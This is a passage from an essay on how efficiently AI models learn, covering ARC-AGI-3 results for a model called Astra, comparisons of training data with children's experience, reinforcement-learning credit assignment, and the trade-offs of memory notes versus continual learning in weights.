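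In its September analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize dropped its expectation that people would stay ahead in action efficiency. It called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation and didn't accuse OpenAI of training the model on similar games. The tone is noticeably different from Chollet's prediction in March, though ARC Prize hasn't withdrawn the argument that reasoning depends on knowledge. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation.

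Marcus, who has long criticised the idea that scaling is sufficient, called Astra impressive but expected it to do best in fields where answers can be checked and to fail often in open-ended work. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two or three years, rather than his earlier estimate of three to five. In April, however, he had named continual learning and memory among the problems that researchers still had to solve.

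The interviews with Sutskever, Sutton and Karpathy predate the full release of ARC-AGI-3, but the results since then don't refute most of what they said, because a model can learn a game in a few hundred actions even if it first needed training on trillions of words and has forgotten the game by the next day.

### The amount of data in training

Frank's estimates imply that language models are trained on at least 25,000 times as many words as a three-year-old has heard. This comparison may be unfair because it counts only words. LeCun points out that a young child also takes in a vast amount of data through the eyes. If we assume two million bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours, a four-year-old has received about $10^{14}$ bytes, at least as much as the text used to train a large language model. But most of those bytes are highly repetitive, and people who are blind from birth still learn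 language and reason well, so the amount of sensory data is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Amodei compares pre-training to something between a person's learning and the evolution of the species, because a network starts with random weights and a baby's brain does not. On this view, we should compare a model's learning within a context to a person's learning on the job. The comparison is partly reasonable, but evolution can pass on only what fits in a genome, which doesn't include the facts of history or the syntax of Python. People learn those from experience, and they need far fewer examples than a model does in training.

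Reinforcement learning can use data even less efficiently. Suppose a model writes a 56,000-token attempt, the average for o3, and the checker marks only the final answer as right or wrong. The result carries at most one bit of information. The algorithm applies that result to every step of the attempt, including any bad steps that preceded a correct answer. Karpathy made much the same criticism in his interview. By contrast, a person who gets a puzzle wrong can usually look back and find the mistake.

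Inefficient learning doesn't matter much for some purposes. A developer pays for pre-training once and can then serve millions of users, so the cost per user may still be low. In subjects with plentiful text or automatic checkers, more data can make up for the inefficiency. It matters where the data don't exist, as with a language that has 200 speakers or a machine that has been running for a week. In those cases, performance depends on how well the model learns from its context, and a large training set helps only if it contains something relevant or has taught the model how to learn.

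Higher leaderboard scores don't necessarily show progress on sample efficiency, which Vakde regards as the most important problem in AI. He deliberately limits his system to the thousand or so public ARC puzzles so that he can't solve the problem by adding data. NVARC needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to score 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while people with no special training averaged 60%. The larger models have since outscored those people, but as far as outsiders can tell, they did it by using more data.

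### What remains after the context ends

A model that has worked out the rules of a game must learn them again in a new context, because its weights haven't changed. This doesn't count against its ability to learn, since a person who learns a game in the morning and forgets it overnight has still learned it. But it prevents the learning from building up across contexts. People become better at a job over months because each thing they learn makes the next one easier.

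Developers currently get around the problem by storing text outside the network. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can write notes that remain available after its context fills up, and search the earlier conversation for details the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this because repeated summaries tended to lose information, such as why an attempted repair had failed. Models have also become better at finding information in a long context. Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test that asks for a specific one of eight similar items hidden in a conversation of 500,000 to one million tokens.

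Notes work well for anything a model can state briefly, such as a password policy or the rule for a mirror, but less well for skills. An experienced mechanic can't write down everything that makes an engine sound wrong, and a beginner wouldn't become an expert by reading the mechanic's notes. Notes also cost money to reread. A model that wrote 2,000 tokens of notes every working day would have about 500,000 after a year, and reading them all would cost $5 each time at Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens. Searching the notes costs less, but the model can miss a relevant note if nothing prompts it to search.

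Storing what the model learns in its weights would avoid these problems but create others. Training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A mistaken conclusion would be harder to remove from the weights than from a page of notes. Since all customers usually share one set of weights, a developer would have to either keep separate changes for each customer or let one customer's private information influence the answers another receives.

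With test-time training, a few examples can change a model's weights in a useful way, at least for a grid puzzle, but the software then discards the change. By continual learning, Hassabis means something closer to keeping thousands of such changes without letting them interfere with one another. Amodei doubts that AI needs to solve this before it becomes enormously useful, since a long enough context could hold what a person learns in days or weeks of work. A long context may be enough for many jobs, but it is less likely to be enough for work that takes years to learn.
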